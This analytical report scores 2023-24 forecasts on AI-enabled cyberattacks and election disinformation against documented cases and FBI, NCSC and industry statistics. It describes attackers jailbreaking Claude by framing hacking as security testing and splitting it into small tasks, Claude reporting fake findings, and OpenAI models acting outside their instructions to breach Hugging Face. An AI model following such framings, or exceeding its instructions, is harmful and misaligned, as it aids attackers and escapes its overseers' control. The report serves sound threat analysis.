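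The same publication describes a seller in Britain who built ransomware with Claude and offered it to other criminals for between $400 and $1,200. Anthropic judged that the seller could not have made the important parts work without AI. The case bears directly on the statement in the NCSC's 2024 assessment that any uplift in malware would go to attackers who were already capable. Anthropic based its judgement on what the seller asked Claude. Those requests show that the seller needed help, but a forum or a hired programmer might also have supplied it.

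#### Malware that consults a language model

On 5 November 2025 Google (2025) reported that attackers had gone beyond using AI for productivity and were deploying "novel AI-enabled malware in active operations". This malware queries a language model while it runs and uses the answer, whereas ordinary malware carries its instructions with it. Its behaviour can therefore change from one computer to another, which may make it harder for security software to recognise.

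Google described this development as still at an early stage. One of its examples, a program that used Gemini to rewrite its own code, was unfinished and could not yet break into a victim's network. But APT28, a Russian military intelligence group, had used another program against Ukraine. That program got its commands from an open model made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

Forest Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a Russian group that overlaps with APT28, was reported in early 2024 to have asked ChatGPT about satellites. Google's January 2025 study of Gemini found little use by Russian groups. Within months of that study, one of those groups was using AI in a live operation, through a model that neither OpenAI nor Google could monitor. Limited use of one company's chatbot did not show what Russian hackers were doing with AI more broadly.

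Google also changed its wording for general readers. The full report described attackers as "deploying" the new malware, while the summary published the same day (Google, 2025) described them as "experimenting with novel AI-enabled operations". The examples support "experimenting" for most of the programs and "deploying" for the attack on Ukraine.

#### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Eight days later Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The company had detected the campaign in mid-September and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them.

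Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The hackers chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each attack, for example to approve the move from studying a network to breaking into it. They got Claude to cooperate by presenting the job as legitimate security testing and splitting it into small tasks. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery. The hackers had to check its results, which slowed them down.

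Dan Goodin's Ars Technica article *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) collected some of the objections from sceptical outside experts. Dan Tentler, who runs the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much out of models that often refused other users' requests or gave them poor results. Kevin Beaumont, an independent security researcher, saw nothing new in the methods, which relied on widely available tools. Others complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let defenders check whether the same intruder has been in their systems. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of frightening people so that governments would regulate open models out of existence.

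Anthropic also had to correct its statement that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. The next day, it changed this to thousands of requests, often several per second. The original rate would have been implausible for any chatbot account. The correction doesn't affect the main claim, but it shows how little outsiders could have checked, since only Anthropic had the records.

The 80% to 90% figure is hard to interpret. Software has long performed most of the steps in a break-in, such as trying thousands of addresses to see which respond, so doing most of the steps doesn't mean supplying most of the skill. People still decided whom to attack and when to go further, and those decisions may matter more than all the rest. Claude's ability to read the results of one step and choose the next seems new, since ordinary scanning software does this only in ways its programmer set beforehand.

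LeCun's suspicion about motive is reasonable, but Anthropic was also announcing that a foreign government had used its product to break into companies, which would be embarrassing to invent. Tentler's doubt is much less convincing now, because other investigators found AI agents at work in break-ins during 2026, some of them with no connection to Anthropic.

### 2026: from assistants to automated attacks

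Google's reports, which continued through 2026, show the change most clearly. The 12 February edition, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), was less alarming than the November announcement. It covered the last three months of 2025 and again described productivity gains for attackers in studying targets, deceiving people and developing malware, along with early signs of what might follow.

By 11 May, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was describing a move to "industrial-scale application" of AI by attackers, based on Mandiant's investigations, Gemini accounts and Google's own research. *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (Larsen, 2026), a summary by a Google analyst, highlights the first case of a criminal group with a zero-day exploit that Google believed AI had helped to develop. The group planned to use the exploit widely, and Google said that finding it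 early "may have prevented" the attack.

The attack was prevented, so there were no victims to count, but Google had the exploit itself. Google described AI's role with the words "believe" and "assistance", which do not establish that AI was essential to making the exploit.

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* for 8 September 2026 describes a case in which attackers took over a cloud computing account, then used AI agents to plan, build and run a mass theft of login details, all in less than six hours. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, said it was now safe to assume that every attacker used AI "in some capacity", according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. This is an assumption rather than a count, and "some capacity" would include using AI to translate a single email.

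The September edition also covered attackers who stole access to AI services. One intruder got into a victim's cloud account, switched on the AI services there and requested more of the graphics hardware that runs AI models, SecurityBrief reports. The victim is billed for this use. The requests initially look to the AI provider like those of an ordinary paying customer, which makes monitoring accounts even harder.

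#### "The era of autonomous attacks"

On 16 November 2026, Google announced that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived". Its main evidence, published that day in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker: Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold* (2026), is exploit_agent, a system that researchers found on an exposed server. Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, explains that the system examined software updates, worked out which flaw each one fixed, and created an attack on computers without the update. It could then launch the attack without a hacker directing each step. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, likewise reports that it exploited the flaws without human input.

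The server also held data stolen from victims, so exploit_agent was more than a prototype. Its operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked.

Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that the tools trade stealth for speed and leave plenty of traces. This may be true of automated attacks in general at this stage, but investigators are more likely to find tools that leave traces, particularly when the owner has left the server open, so a stealthier system might exist that no one has described.

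Google's descriptions of the role people played do not quite agree. Google said in its publicity that the system worked "all without human involvement", but its analysts placed the threat at "Stage 5", which *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'* (Mancini, 2026) describes as AI carrying out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. The descriptions could both be accurate if a person set up the system and picked the kind of target, and the software did the rest. If so, Otto's "fully automated" describes the attack accurately but not the whole criminal enterprise.

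In May 2025 the NCSC forecast that "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" were unlikely to 2027. The Russian-speaking hackers came close to automating their attack from start to finish, but it is doubtful that the attack was advanced, since the flaws were public and the victims could have protected themselves by installing an update. Hultquist said that attackers were mostly still "going after known, unfixed issues", but with much greater speed and scale. The NCSC had also been almost certain that AI would shorten the time between the announcement of a flaw and the first attacks on it, as exploit_agent did.

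Google mentioned two other systems. One, called CAIRN, appeared in attempts to break into organisations that included American aerospace companies. Hackers used the other, based on a system called PentAGI, to scan organisations across Asia for weaknesses, which is a much earlier stage of an attack than stealing data.

The three best-documented cases of AI doing most of an attack differ in how much is known about the results.

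| Case | What people did | Targets | Known successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion with Claude Code, 2025 | One hacker directed the campaign | Not known | At least 17 organisations |
| Espionage with Claude, 2025 | Chose targets, approved four to six key steps per attack | About 30 | "A small number" |
| exploit_agent, 2026 | At least one operator | Not known | Some stolen data; number undisclosed |

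The espionage campaign is the only case where both targets and successes were reported, and the successes were given only as "a small number." If that means four, the success rate was about 13%. Nobody has published the same hackers' success rate without AI, so there is no way to tell whether 13% is good. A count of successes alone, like the 17 in the extortion case, doesn't show how often the method fails.

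Google's announcement of exploit_agent also advertised its AI Threat Defense, which combines several of its products. Hultquist argued that defenders would have to adopt AI agents of their own or risk falling behind. Google's commercial motive is a reason to ask how many victims there were, but it does not account for a server full of stolen data.

In one of the year's best-known break-ins, in July 2026, OpenAI's own models acted outside their instructions and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A tally of AI-driven intrusions would include this case, but no criminal was behind it, so it isn't evidence of what criminals were doing.

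### The theft from Binance

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korean hackers (*FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, The Record, 2026). The theft was more than 700 times the most that the demands in the Claude Code extortion case could have totaled.

Headlines about the theft often mentioned AI because the thieves had hijacked an AI tool. According to Binance's own investigation, which Futurism covered in November, the thieves also held sham job interviews during months of preparation. North Korean hackers have used fake recruitment for years, so the interviews were hardly a sign of new technology.

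The AI tool belonged to Binance, the victim. Ori Segal, a security executive, told The Jerusalem Post that the tool was the only new element of the hack and that the other steps needed no AI (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, 2026).

Most forecasters in 2023 and 2024 expected AI to make criminals more capable, but in this theft a company had given its own software access that thieves could misuse. The NCSC's 2025 warning about attacks on companies' own AI systems fits the Binance case much better than any prediction about phishing.

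Nothing published about the theft shows AI contributing to the interviews, and the group could plainly have run them without it. A chatbot may still have helped the thieves to prepare. Google saw North Korean groups use Gemini during 2024 to draft cover letters and research jobs, probably as part of an effort to place workers secretly in Western companies.

### Tests in a network with no defenders

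The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, builds simulated company networks and measures how far a model can get into them. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest network without help in every run they completed. The institute had secured the network carefully and had not planted a way in, and both models did original security research to succeed.

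Progress had been fast. The first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, did so only in April. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never beat the hardest network. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so the price would not stop a criminal who could get the same performance.

Attackers would have difficulty getting the same results from the public versions of the models. The institute tested the models with their safeguards switched off, while public users have to get past those safeguards and risk OpenAI noticing and closing their accounts. A setup mistake also gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended.

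Nobody was defending the network, either. In a real company, security staff and monitoring software may spot an intruder, disconnect a computer or change the passwords during the attack. The criminal tools that Google found in November left obvious traces, but these hurt an attacker only if someone is looking for them. A test with active defenders would measure whether a model can stay hidden and recover after being removed, which are different skills from finding a way through the network.

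Even a perfectly realistic test would show only what a model can do when asked. Whether criminals use it depends on whether they can get such a model, know how to direct it, and find it better than their existing methods. Many don't need to find new flaws while thousands of companies leave published ones unfixed for weeks. The Binance thieves took $6.3 billion through months of deception and a tool their victim had supplied.

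The test is still relevant to forecasts because it shows that some kinds of attack that were impossible in 2024 are now possible. It also complicates the NCSC's forecast about fully automated attacks, at least if laboratory systems count. A model that does original research to get through a secured network is clearly advanced, but these models began with extra access, so even this was not quite an attack from start to finish. A criminal who matched it might go unrecorded for months, until a mistake or a tip alerted investigators.

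## Did cyberattacks increase, and was AI the cause?

Reported cybercrime increased after 2022. Losses reported to the FBI doubled between 2022 and 2025, and Britain's NCSC handled more than twice as many "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2025 as in the year before. But reported losses grew faster before ChatGPT's release than they have since, and AI-related losses made up only about 4% of the 2025 total in the FBI's first count of them. Such figures can show whether the trend changed when AI arrived, but not how many attacks there would have been without AI.

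### Losses reported to the FBI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) takes complaints from the public and publishes the total losses each year. The figures here come from the FBI's *2021 Internet Crime Report*, *2023 Internet Crime Report*, *2024 IC3 Annual Report* and *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026).

| Year | Reported losses | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $1.4 billion | |
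| 2018 | $2.7 billion | 93% |
| 2019 | $3.5 billion | 30% |
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | 20% |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | 64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | 49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | 26% |

Almost all of the 2022 losses came before ChatGPT's release on 30 November. Losses grew from $1.4 billion in 2017 to $10.3 billion in 2022, a compound rate of 49% a year. They then grew 27% a year to reach $20.9 billion in 2025. A jump in 2018 exaggerates this slowdown, but even measured from 2018, losses grew 40% a year before ChatGPT. If they had kept growing at 40%, they would have reached about $28 billion in 2025.

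Dollar losses rose by an average of $1.8 billion a year up to 2022 and $3.5 billion a year afterwards. But losses had already risen by $3.4 billion in 2022 alone, and three more rises of that size would have brought the total to $20.5 billion, very close to the actual figure.

So the later years do not break the earlier trend on either measure. This is only weak evidence against an AI effect, because the earlier trend is erratic. The pandemic also moved much of life online in 2020 and 2021, which probably inflated the earlier growth used for comparison. If AI had added five percentage points to growth in 2025, or about $800 million, nobody could have distinguished it from the usual swings.

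### Which crimes grew

The total hides large differences between crimes. In business email compromise, shown in the table below, a criminal poses as a boss or supplier to get a company to send money.

| FBI figures | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud, losses | $1.5bn | $3.3bn | $4.6bn | $6.6bn | $8.6bn |
| Business email compromise, losses | $2.4bn | $2.7bn | $2.9bn | $2.8bn | $3.0bn |
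| Phishing and spoofing, complaints | 342,494 | 321,136 | 298,878 | 193,407 | 191,561 |
| Ransomware, complaints | 3,729 | 2,385 | 2,825 | 3,156 | 3,611 |

Investment fraud accounts for half of the increase in total losses since 2022. Most of it now involves fake cryptocurrency platforms, and the FBI attributes these scams largely to gangs in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to do the work. A chatbot can take over some of the conversations, and the FBI says scammers use AI to produce thousands of them. But losses from investment fraud had already more than doubled during 2022, before criminals had ChatGPT.

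Business email compromise should be a better test of AI-written email, since the crime depends on a convincing message. Losses from it rose by only 11% in the three years after 2022, and complaints by 13%. Those figures are hard to reconcile with a large advantage for criminals, though companies may have improved their payment checks about as fast as criminals improved their emails.

Phishing complaints fell by 40% over the same three years, but a change in who reports to the FBI could explain the whole drop. The centre received 288,355 complaints from the United Kingdom in 2023, 102,692 in 2024 and 4,106 in 2025. The number of British victims can't have fallen by 99% in two years, so the way their complaints reached the FBI must have changed. In 2024, British complaints fell by about 186,000, more than the worldwide fall of 105,000 in phishing complaints.

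The same change hides a rise in total complaints. The reported total fell from 880,418 in 2023 to 859,532 in 2024, then rose to 1,008,597 in 2025. Without the British complaints, it rose 28% in 2024 and 33% in 2025.

Changes in definitions also affect the figures. In 2024 the FBI reported 263,455 complaints about "cyber threats", which matches the sum of phishing, personal data breaches, ransomware and three smaller crimes. In 2025 it removed phishing and personal data breaches from the category and added breaches of organisations' data, for a total of about 10,150 complaints. Comparing the two totals without adjusting for this change would show a 96% fall in cyber threats.

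Cryptocurrency prices affect the loss totals because cryptocurrency was involved in $11.4 billion of the 2025 losses, more than half. A victim who sends one bitcoin loses more dollars when the price is high, and a boom makes fake investments more believable. Bitcoin's price rose more than fivefold between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024. Price can't be the whole explanation, though, because investment fraud also doubled in 2022, when bitcoin lost more than 60% of its value.

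### Ransomware

Ransomware complaints to the FBI fell sharply in 2022 and have risen every year since, but the 2025 figure is still below the 2021 figure. The number depends heavily on how many victims report. When the FBI got inside the Hive gang's systems, it found that only about 20% of Hive's victims had gone to the police. If that share rose from 20% to 25%, complaints would rise by a quarter even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

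The FBI's figures for ransomware losses are even less useful, because they leave out lost business and repairs, and some victims report no loss. Reported losses fell from $59.6 million in 2023 to $12.5 million in 2024, then rose to $32.3 million.

Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, has better data on ransoms. It tracked about $820 million in payments in 2025, down from $892 million in 2024, while the number of attacks gangs claimed rose 50%, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* reports that payments fell for a second year, to below their 2020 and 2021 totals.

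The reported fall in ransomware revenue in 2025 may disappear as Chainalysis identifies more payments. It first put the 2024 total at $813 million and later raised it for this reason, and it expects the 2025 total to reach $900 million. Its first estimate for 2025 was about 1% higher than its first estimate for 2024.

The share of ransomware victims who paid fell from 78.9% in 2022 to 63.8% in 2024 and then to 28% in 2025, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. If gangs claimed 100 victims in 2024 and 150 in 2025, about 64 would have paid in 2024 and 42 in 2025, a drop of a third even though claimed attacks rose by half. Gangs publish these claims themselves, and listing companies they never seriously harmed could explain both the rise in claimed attacks and the fall in the share who pay.

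Police action also affects the figures. The FBI disrupted LockBit, one of the most active ransomware gangs, in 2024, and says that the decryption keys it has given to victims since 2022 have saved them over $800 million in ransoms. When a gang breaks up, the people who carried out its attacks tend to join another. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* (2026) describes this pattern, and counts 14 groups that disappeared at the start of 2026 and 21 that appeared. An arrest can therefore reduce payments in one quarter and strengthen a rival gang in the next, and neither change is caused by AI.

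### Serious incidents in Britain

The NCSC's figures show the sharpest rise. It handled 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025). But the total number of incidents that needed its support was almost unchanged, at 429 compared with 430. That total was 371 in the year to August 2023, according to the NCSC's *Risk facing UK "widely underestimated", cyber chief to warn* (2024).

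The share of incidents that the NCSC classed as nationally significant therefore rose from 21% to 48% in one year. Attacks may have become much more serious, or the NCSC may have spent more of its limited staff time on the worst cases. Chatham House's *The UK must prioritize cybersecurity or be left dangerously exposed* (2025) treats the increase as a sign of a dramatically worse threat. The attacks on large British companies that year give that reading some support, but the totals alone cannot confirm it.

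None of these counts records whether the attackers used AI. In December 2024 the NCSC stated as fact that criminals were using AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks, but it cited its own forecast from that January as evidence. Its figures show a clearer link to hostile governments. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026) reports a lecture in which the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that the agency had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and believed that about 75% were linked to states. Those states may well have used AI, but wars and rivalries gave them reasons to attack that were unrelated to AI.

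### How intruders got in

The forecasts of 2023 and early 2024 mostly expected AI to help attackers through phishing. According to SecurityWeek, phishing emails began 22% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2022 and 6% in 2025. Total intrusions would have had to grow almost fourfold for the number that began with phishing to stay the same. Mandiant's clients are mostly organisations with a serious break-in, so these figures are weak evidence about scams on individuals.

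The telecoms company Verizon publishes a yearly study of data breaches from many organisations. The 2025 edition found phishing in 14% of 12,195 breaches and stolen passwords in 32% (ASIS International, 2025). Phishing may still have become more effective per message. The 2026 edition found rising success rates, with scams on mobile phones working 40% better (Verizon, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds*, 2026).

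The larger change was in software flaws, which attackers got in through in 31% of breaches in Verizon's 2026 edition, up from 20% the year before (Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*). Flaws overtook stolen passwords for the first time. Verizon's announcement linked this to AI, which it said was speeding up attacks "from months to hours". CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that the study's researchers put more of the blame on slow repairs. The typical organisation used to take 32 days to install a fix and now takes almost two weeks longer. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) adds that organisations had many more urgent flaws to fix. The data end in October 2025, so they include hardly any of the automated attacks that investigators have found since.

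Attackers have also become faster. In 2018, the first known attack on a flaw came an average of 63 days after the release of a fix. The average was one day before the fix in 2024 and an estimated seven days before it in 2025, according to Google figures reported in Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

Most of that fall came too early for AI to explain it. Mandiant's earlier figures dropped from 32 days for 2021 and 2022 to five days for 2023, a year in which Mandiant found that attackers made only limited use of generative AI.

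A few long-running secret attacks, typical of spies, can also make the average negative even when most attacks come after the fix. If attackers exploit nine flaws five days after the fix and a tenth 115 days before it, the average is minus seven days. The negative average therefore doesn't establish that attackers routinely strike before a fix exists, which is how Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) interprets it. A system like exploit_agent, which works out a flaw by studying the fix, can bring the time between fix and attack close to zero but never below it.

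### Arup, and fraud with cloned faces and voices

AI's role is easiest to show in frauds where the victim pays after seeing or hearing a fake person. The best-known case happened in January 2024 at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm. A finance employee there suspected phishing after receiving a message, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain, that asked for a secret transaction.

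The fraudsters then invited the employee to a video call on which every other participant was fake. The supposed chief financial officer and several colleagues looked and sounded right, and the employee's doubts went away. The employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) to five Hong Kong bank accounts, and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office. Hong Kong police described the case that February without naming the firm, and Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim.

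The police believed that the fraudsters had downloaded videos of the executives beforehand and used AI to add voices. The people on screen gave orders but hardly interacted with the employee, and the fraudsters followed up with messages and more calls. So the technology was less advanced than imitating several people live would have required.

The case is unusually good evidence of cause because the same employee distrusted the written request and then believed the video call, which is close to a comparison with and without the deepfake. The comparison is imperfect because criminals already had a simpler version of the trick. The FBI's account of 2021 describes fraudsters who joined video meetings as a chief executive, showed a still photograph with no sound or with deepfake audio, and blamed a bad connection. That might have worked on the Arup employee too, though a photograph would have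 done little to reassure someone already suspicious. Calling a number the company already had on file, which the FBI recommends before any such payment, would probably have stopped either version.

Nobody broke into Arup's computers, so a count of hacked networks would leave the case out. The closest official totals for such frauds are the FBI's 2025 figures, which include 135 complaints of business email compromise involving AI, with losses of $30.3 million. Arup's loss equaled 85% of that amount, so one or two large cases could double or halve the total.

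The FBI also counted more than $5 million in losses to "distress" scams, in which a caller pretends to be a relative in trouble, sometimes using a cloned voice. It reported $2.7 million in losses to emergency scams in 2024. If the two categories match, losses nearly doubled. The $5 million is still a tiny part of the $20.9 billion.

### The 1,265% rise in phishing

In October 2023, SlashNext, a company that sold email security, reported that malicious phishing emails had risen 1,265% since the last quarter of 2022. ChatGPT came out in that quarter, and many articles and sales presentations have cited the figure as proof that ChatGPT caused the rise.

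A rise of 1,265% means nearly 14 times as many emails, but it is hard to interpret without the starting number. FBI data show an even larger rise in phishing complaints from people aged 60 and over, from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025, or 1,583%, while phishing complaints from everybody fell by 36%. Both figures are correct, but they count complaints, so they don't measure how much phishing there was.

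SlashNext counted what its own systems detected, so new customers or a better detector would raise the count even if criminals sent no more email than before. The company had no way to tell how many of the messages a chatbot had written, so the link to ChatGPT rests on the timing of the increase.

Other records from 2023 don't fit a 14-fold increase in harmful email. Complaints to the FBI about phishing fell by 7% that year, and complaints about business email compromise fell by 2%. The figures could be consistent if spam filters caught nearly all of the extra messages. In that case, attacks would have increased enormously with little change in harm, which is not what people cite the 14-fold figure to show.

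### How much of the increase was AI?

The FBI recorded 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, about 2% of all complaints, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all losses. The FBI had no such category before, so there is no trend yet. Even if AI caused all of those losses, total losses would still have grown by 20% in 2025 without them, instead of 26%.

The true share could be higher than 4% because, as the FBI points out, victims often can't tell that a chatbot wrote to them. It could also be lower, because the FBI labels a complaint AI-related whenever it refers to AI. Investment fraud makes up 71% of the AI-related losses, and a victim of a fake "AI trading" platform would presumably be counted even if the criminals used no AI.

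| Measure | What happened | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| All losses reported to the FBI | Doubled, 2022 to 2025 | 4% of 2025 losses mention AI; true share unknown |
| Business email compromise | Losses up 11%, 2022 to 2025 | 1% of 2025 losses mention AI; true share unknown |
| Ransom payments | Down 8% in 2025, may be revised to a small rise | Unknown |
| Ransomware attacks claimed by gangs | Up 50% in 2025 | Unknown |
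| Nationally significant incidents, UK | 89 to 204 in a year | Unknown |
| Intrusions that began with a phishing email, Mandiant | 22% in 2022, 6% in 2025 | At most 6% of the 2025 intrusions |
| Breaches that began with a software flaw, Verizon | 20% to 31% in a year | Unknown; researchers blame slow repairs more |

The 6% limit is the only firm one in the table, because AI-written phishing emails can't have led to more intrusions than all phishing emails did. The limit doesn't cover phone calls with cloned voices, or any use of AI after an intruder had gained access.

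Almost all of these series stop at the end of 2025 or earlier, and AI systems became much better at finding software flaws during 2026. Horne warned at the launch of the NCSC's annual review on 3 November 2026 of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents within months, because AI can now find and exploit old weaknesses on a huge scale. Software companies are already fixing far more flaws, including more than a thousand in one month in Linux, the operating system that runs most servers. But experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that use such flaws, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

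## How do the forecasts score, claim by claim?

Of 36 predictions made in 2023 and 2024, 17 came true, seven came partly true, three failed and nine cannot be scored. The 36 are the 16 registered predictions about elections, the 19 about cyberattacks, and one further NCSC judgement about novice hackers. The record is less impressive than it looks because ten of the 17 successes were predictions that something would not happen or would stay much as it was.

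### Elections, level by level

Predictions that people would use AI came true. For *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*, Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues collected 231 deepfakes that appeared around the US election between May and December 2024, nearly one a day.

Predictions of large-scale AI disinformation in elections failed. AI accounted for about 6% of the viral falsehoods in the News Literacy Project's collection, and Tuquero found that it did not drive the late-campaign story about immigrants eating pets. Later elections don't yet show that the predictions were merely early. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* found that 5.86% of election-related images were deepfakes, but most were harmless or non-political, and the harmful ones drew 0.12% of views. In the 2026 midterms, AI ads accounted for less than 2% of projected ad spending.

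Predictions of a large effect on votes also failed, since nobody has found one. No affordable survey could detect a shift of a few hundredths of a percentage point, so predictions of a small effect cannot be scored.

Predictions that AI would disrupt elections failed. No AI fake is known to have halted a vote or changed a winner in 2024, and nobody has shown that generative AI caused the election annulment in Romania.

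Some of the loudest warnings made no testable prediction. Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, likened AI disinformation to an "atomic bomb", according to the Munich Security Conference. Hetzner (2024), in *AI deepfakes could decide the election in November, experts warn*, quoted consultants who feared that AI could sway a close vote, and noted that 44,000 votes in three swing states had settled the 2020 race. Almost anything could decide an election that close, so no result would have refuted the claim that AI could.

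| Election prediction | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Altman: nervous about one-to-one persuasion | Cannot be scored | A worry, with no event |
| Marcus: outsiders will use AI to affect elections | Partly borne out | Russia and Iran used it; nobody has shown an effect |
| Kapoor and Narayanan: cheaper disinformation, no new powers | Borne out | The 2024 fakes were cheap, and older methods could have produced them |
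| Schmidt: elections awash with AI fakes | Partly borne out | Fakes appeared, but no flood |
| Simon, Altay and Mercier: fears are overblown | Borne out | No measurable change in votes |
| Brennan Center: familiar security risks | Borne out for 2024 | The known trouble, such as emailed bomb threats, was of old kinds |
| NCSC: language models will fabricate content | Borne out | Turing researchers found 16 viral AI cases in the British election, and chatbots were in wide use |
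| NCSC: deepfake campaigns will become more advanced | Cannot be scored | No measure of "advanced" |
| World Economic Forum: misinformation may radically disrupt several elections | Partly borne out | One annulment, Romania's, with a loose link to false information |
| Grace and colleagues: 86% of researchers concerned | Cannot be scored | Measures concern, over thirty years |
| CISA: no new risks to election infrastructure | Borne out | No new kind of attack came to light |
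| US Homeland Security: more opportunities for interference | Cannot be scored | True even if nobody took them |
| Alan Turing Institute: little effect on the British result, some damage to trust | Partly borne out | No sign of an effect on the result; nobody measured the damage to trust |
| ODNI, September: no revolution so far | Cannot be scored | Describes the present |
| ODNI, October: some foreign posts AI-made | Borne out | Russia and Iran were already using AI, though actors performed in the best-known late fakes |
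| ODNI, October: no undetected tampering that changes the result | Borne out | No evidence of tampering has emerged |

No forecast in the table is rated "not borne out", which is too generous to the forecasters. Schmidt gets partial credit because a few fakes appeared, but he expected a flood and was wrong about the scale. The World Economic Forum gets partial credit because of a single election, and only because its claim covered misinformation of every kind.

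Four of the official statements have both a probability word and an outcome. If each word is assigned the midpoint of its range on the British yardstick, the two "almost certainly" statements (NCSC and ODNI) score 0.0009 each and the two "likely" statements (CISA and ODNI) score 0.12 each. The average is 0.06, which is good, but the questions were easy.

#### The dissenters

The academics who expected little effect were right about 2024, but this was not a strong test of their view, because "no measurable change" was the likely finding whether or not a few thousand votes moved. Kapoor and Narayanan later summarized their position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's review as a prediction that AI would not cause a misinformation apocalypse, which almost nothing short of catastrophe would have contradicted. Like Schmidt, they had also expected a deluge of AI material, and their forecast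 of its quantity was no more accurate than his.

Two veterans of campaign technology, Lindsay and Dale (2024), made a forecast with a clearer deadline. In *5 Predictions About How AI Will (and Won't) Affect the 2024 U.S. Election*, they correctly predicted that the worst fears would not come true that year.

Simon and Altay place the alarm in a "cycle of technology panics". Their argument from past cases is reasonable, and it would have given better forecasts than most pundits did in 2018, 2020 and 2024. But it applies to every new technology, so we cannot use it to identify the one that turns out to be dangerous. The dissenters' claims about advertisements and posts have held up so far in 2026, but the stronger effects of chatbots in experiments have not yet been tested in a real campaign.

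### Cyberattacks, apart from the NCSC

| Cyber prediction | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| BlackBerry survey: successful attack credited to ChatGPT within one or two years | Not borne out, early | Microsoft and OpenAI had found no significant attack by February 2024; clear cases came in 2025, with a rival chatbot |
| Europol: criminals can phish faster and at greater scale | Cannot be scored | Describes what they could do |
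| Europol: "dark LLMs" may become an important business | Cannot be scored | No date, no measure of importance |
| Joyce: AI will not replace hackers in the near term | Borne out | People still directed the attacks of 2025 |
| Joyce: several successful uses by April 2024 | Partly borne out | Many attackers used AI; confirmed successes were few, apart from the Arup fraud |
| Cantos and colleagues: use may remain limited | Cannot be scored | Almost any outcome fits |
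| UK government: AI amplifies old risks more than it creates new ones | Borne out | Phishing, fraud and help with code dominated |
| UK government: less skilled attackers gain new abilities by 2025 | Borne out | Anthropic's cases of August 2025, if the deadline includes that year |
| UK government: scams, fraud and ransomware grow because of AI | Partly borne out | AI fraud is well documented; AI's share of ransomware is unknown |
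| UK government: full automation unlikely by 2025 | Borne out | No known case by the end of 2025 |
| Google Cloud: AI phishing at scale in 2024 | Partly borne out | Attackers used AI for phishing; nobody measured the scale |
| Kopcienski: no AI-created malware in 2024 | Borne out | OpenAI saw no substantially new malware, though chatbots did write simple scripts |
| World Economic Forum survey: AI favours attackers | Cannot be scored | Nobody defined "overall advantage" |

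Two of these verdicts depend on how a term is defined. BlackBerry's respondents are scored *early* only if "ChatGPT" means chatbots in general. Kopcienski's forecast would be wrong if a beginner's script counted as malware.

### The NCSC's judgements of January 2024

The NCSC's two-year assessment is the only document from the period with enough probability words to be scored on its own. The table lists the midpoint of each phrase's probability range and the outcome as of January 2026.

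| Judgement | Probability | Outcome | Brier score | Score if the outcome went the other way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI increases the volume and impact of attacks | 0.97 | Probably yes | 0.0009 | 0.94 |
| AI makes reconnaissance and social engineering more effective | 0.97 | Probably yes | 0.0009 | 0.94 |
| More advanced uses arrive before 2025 | 0.30 | No | 0.09 | 0.49 |
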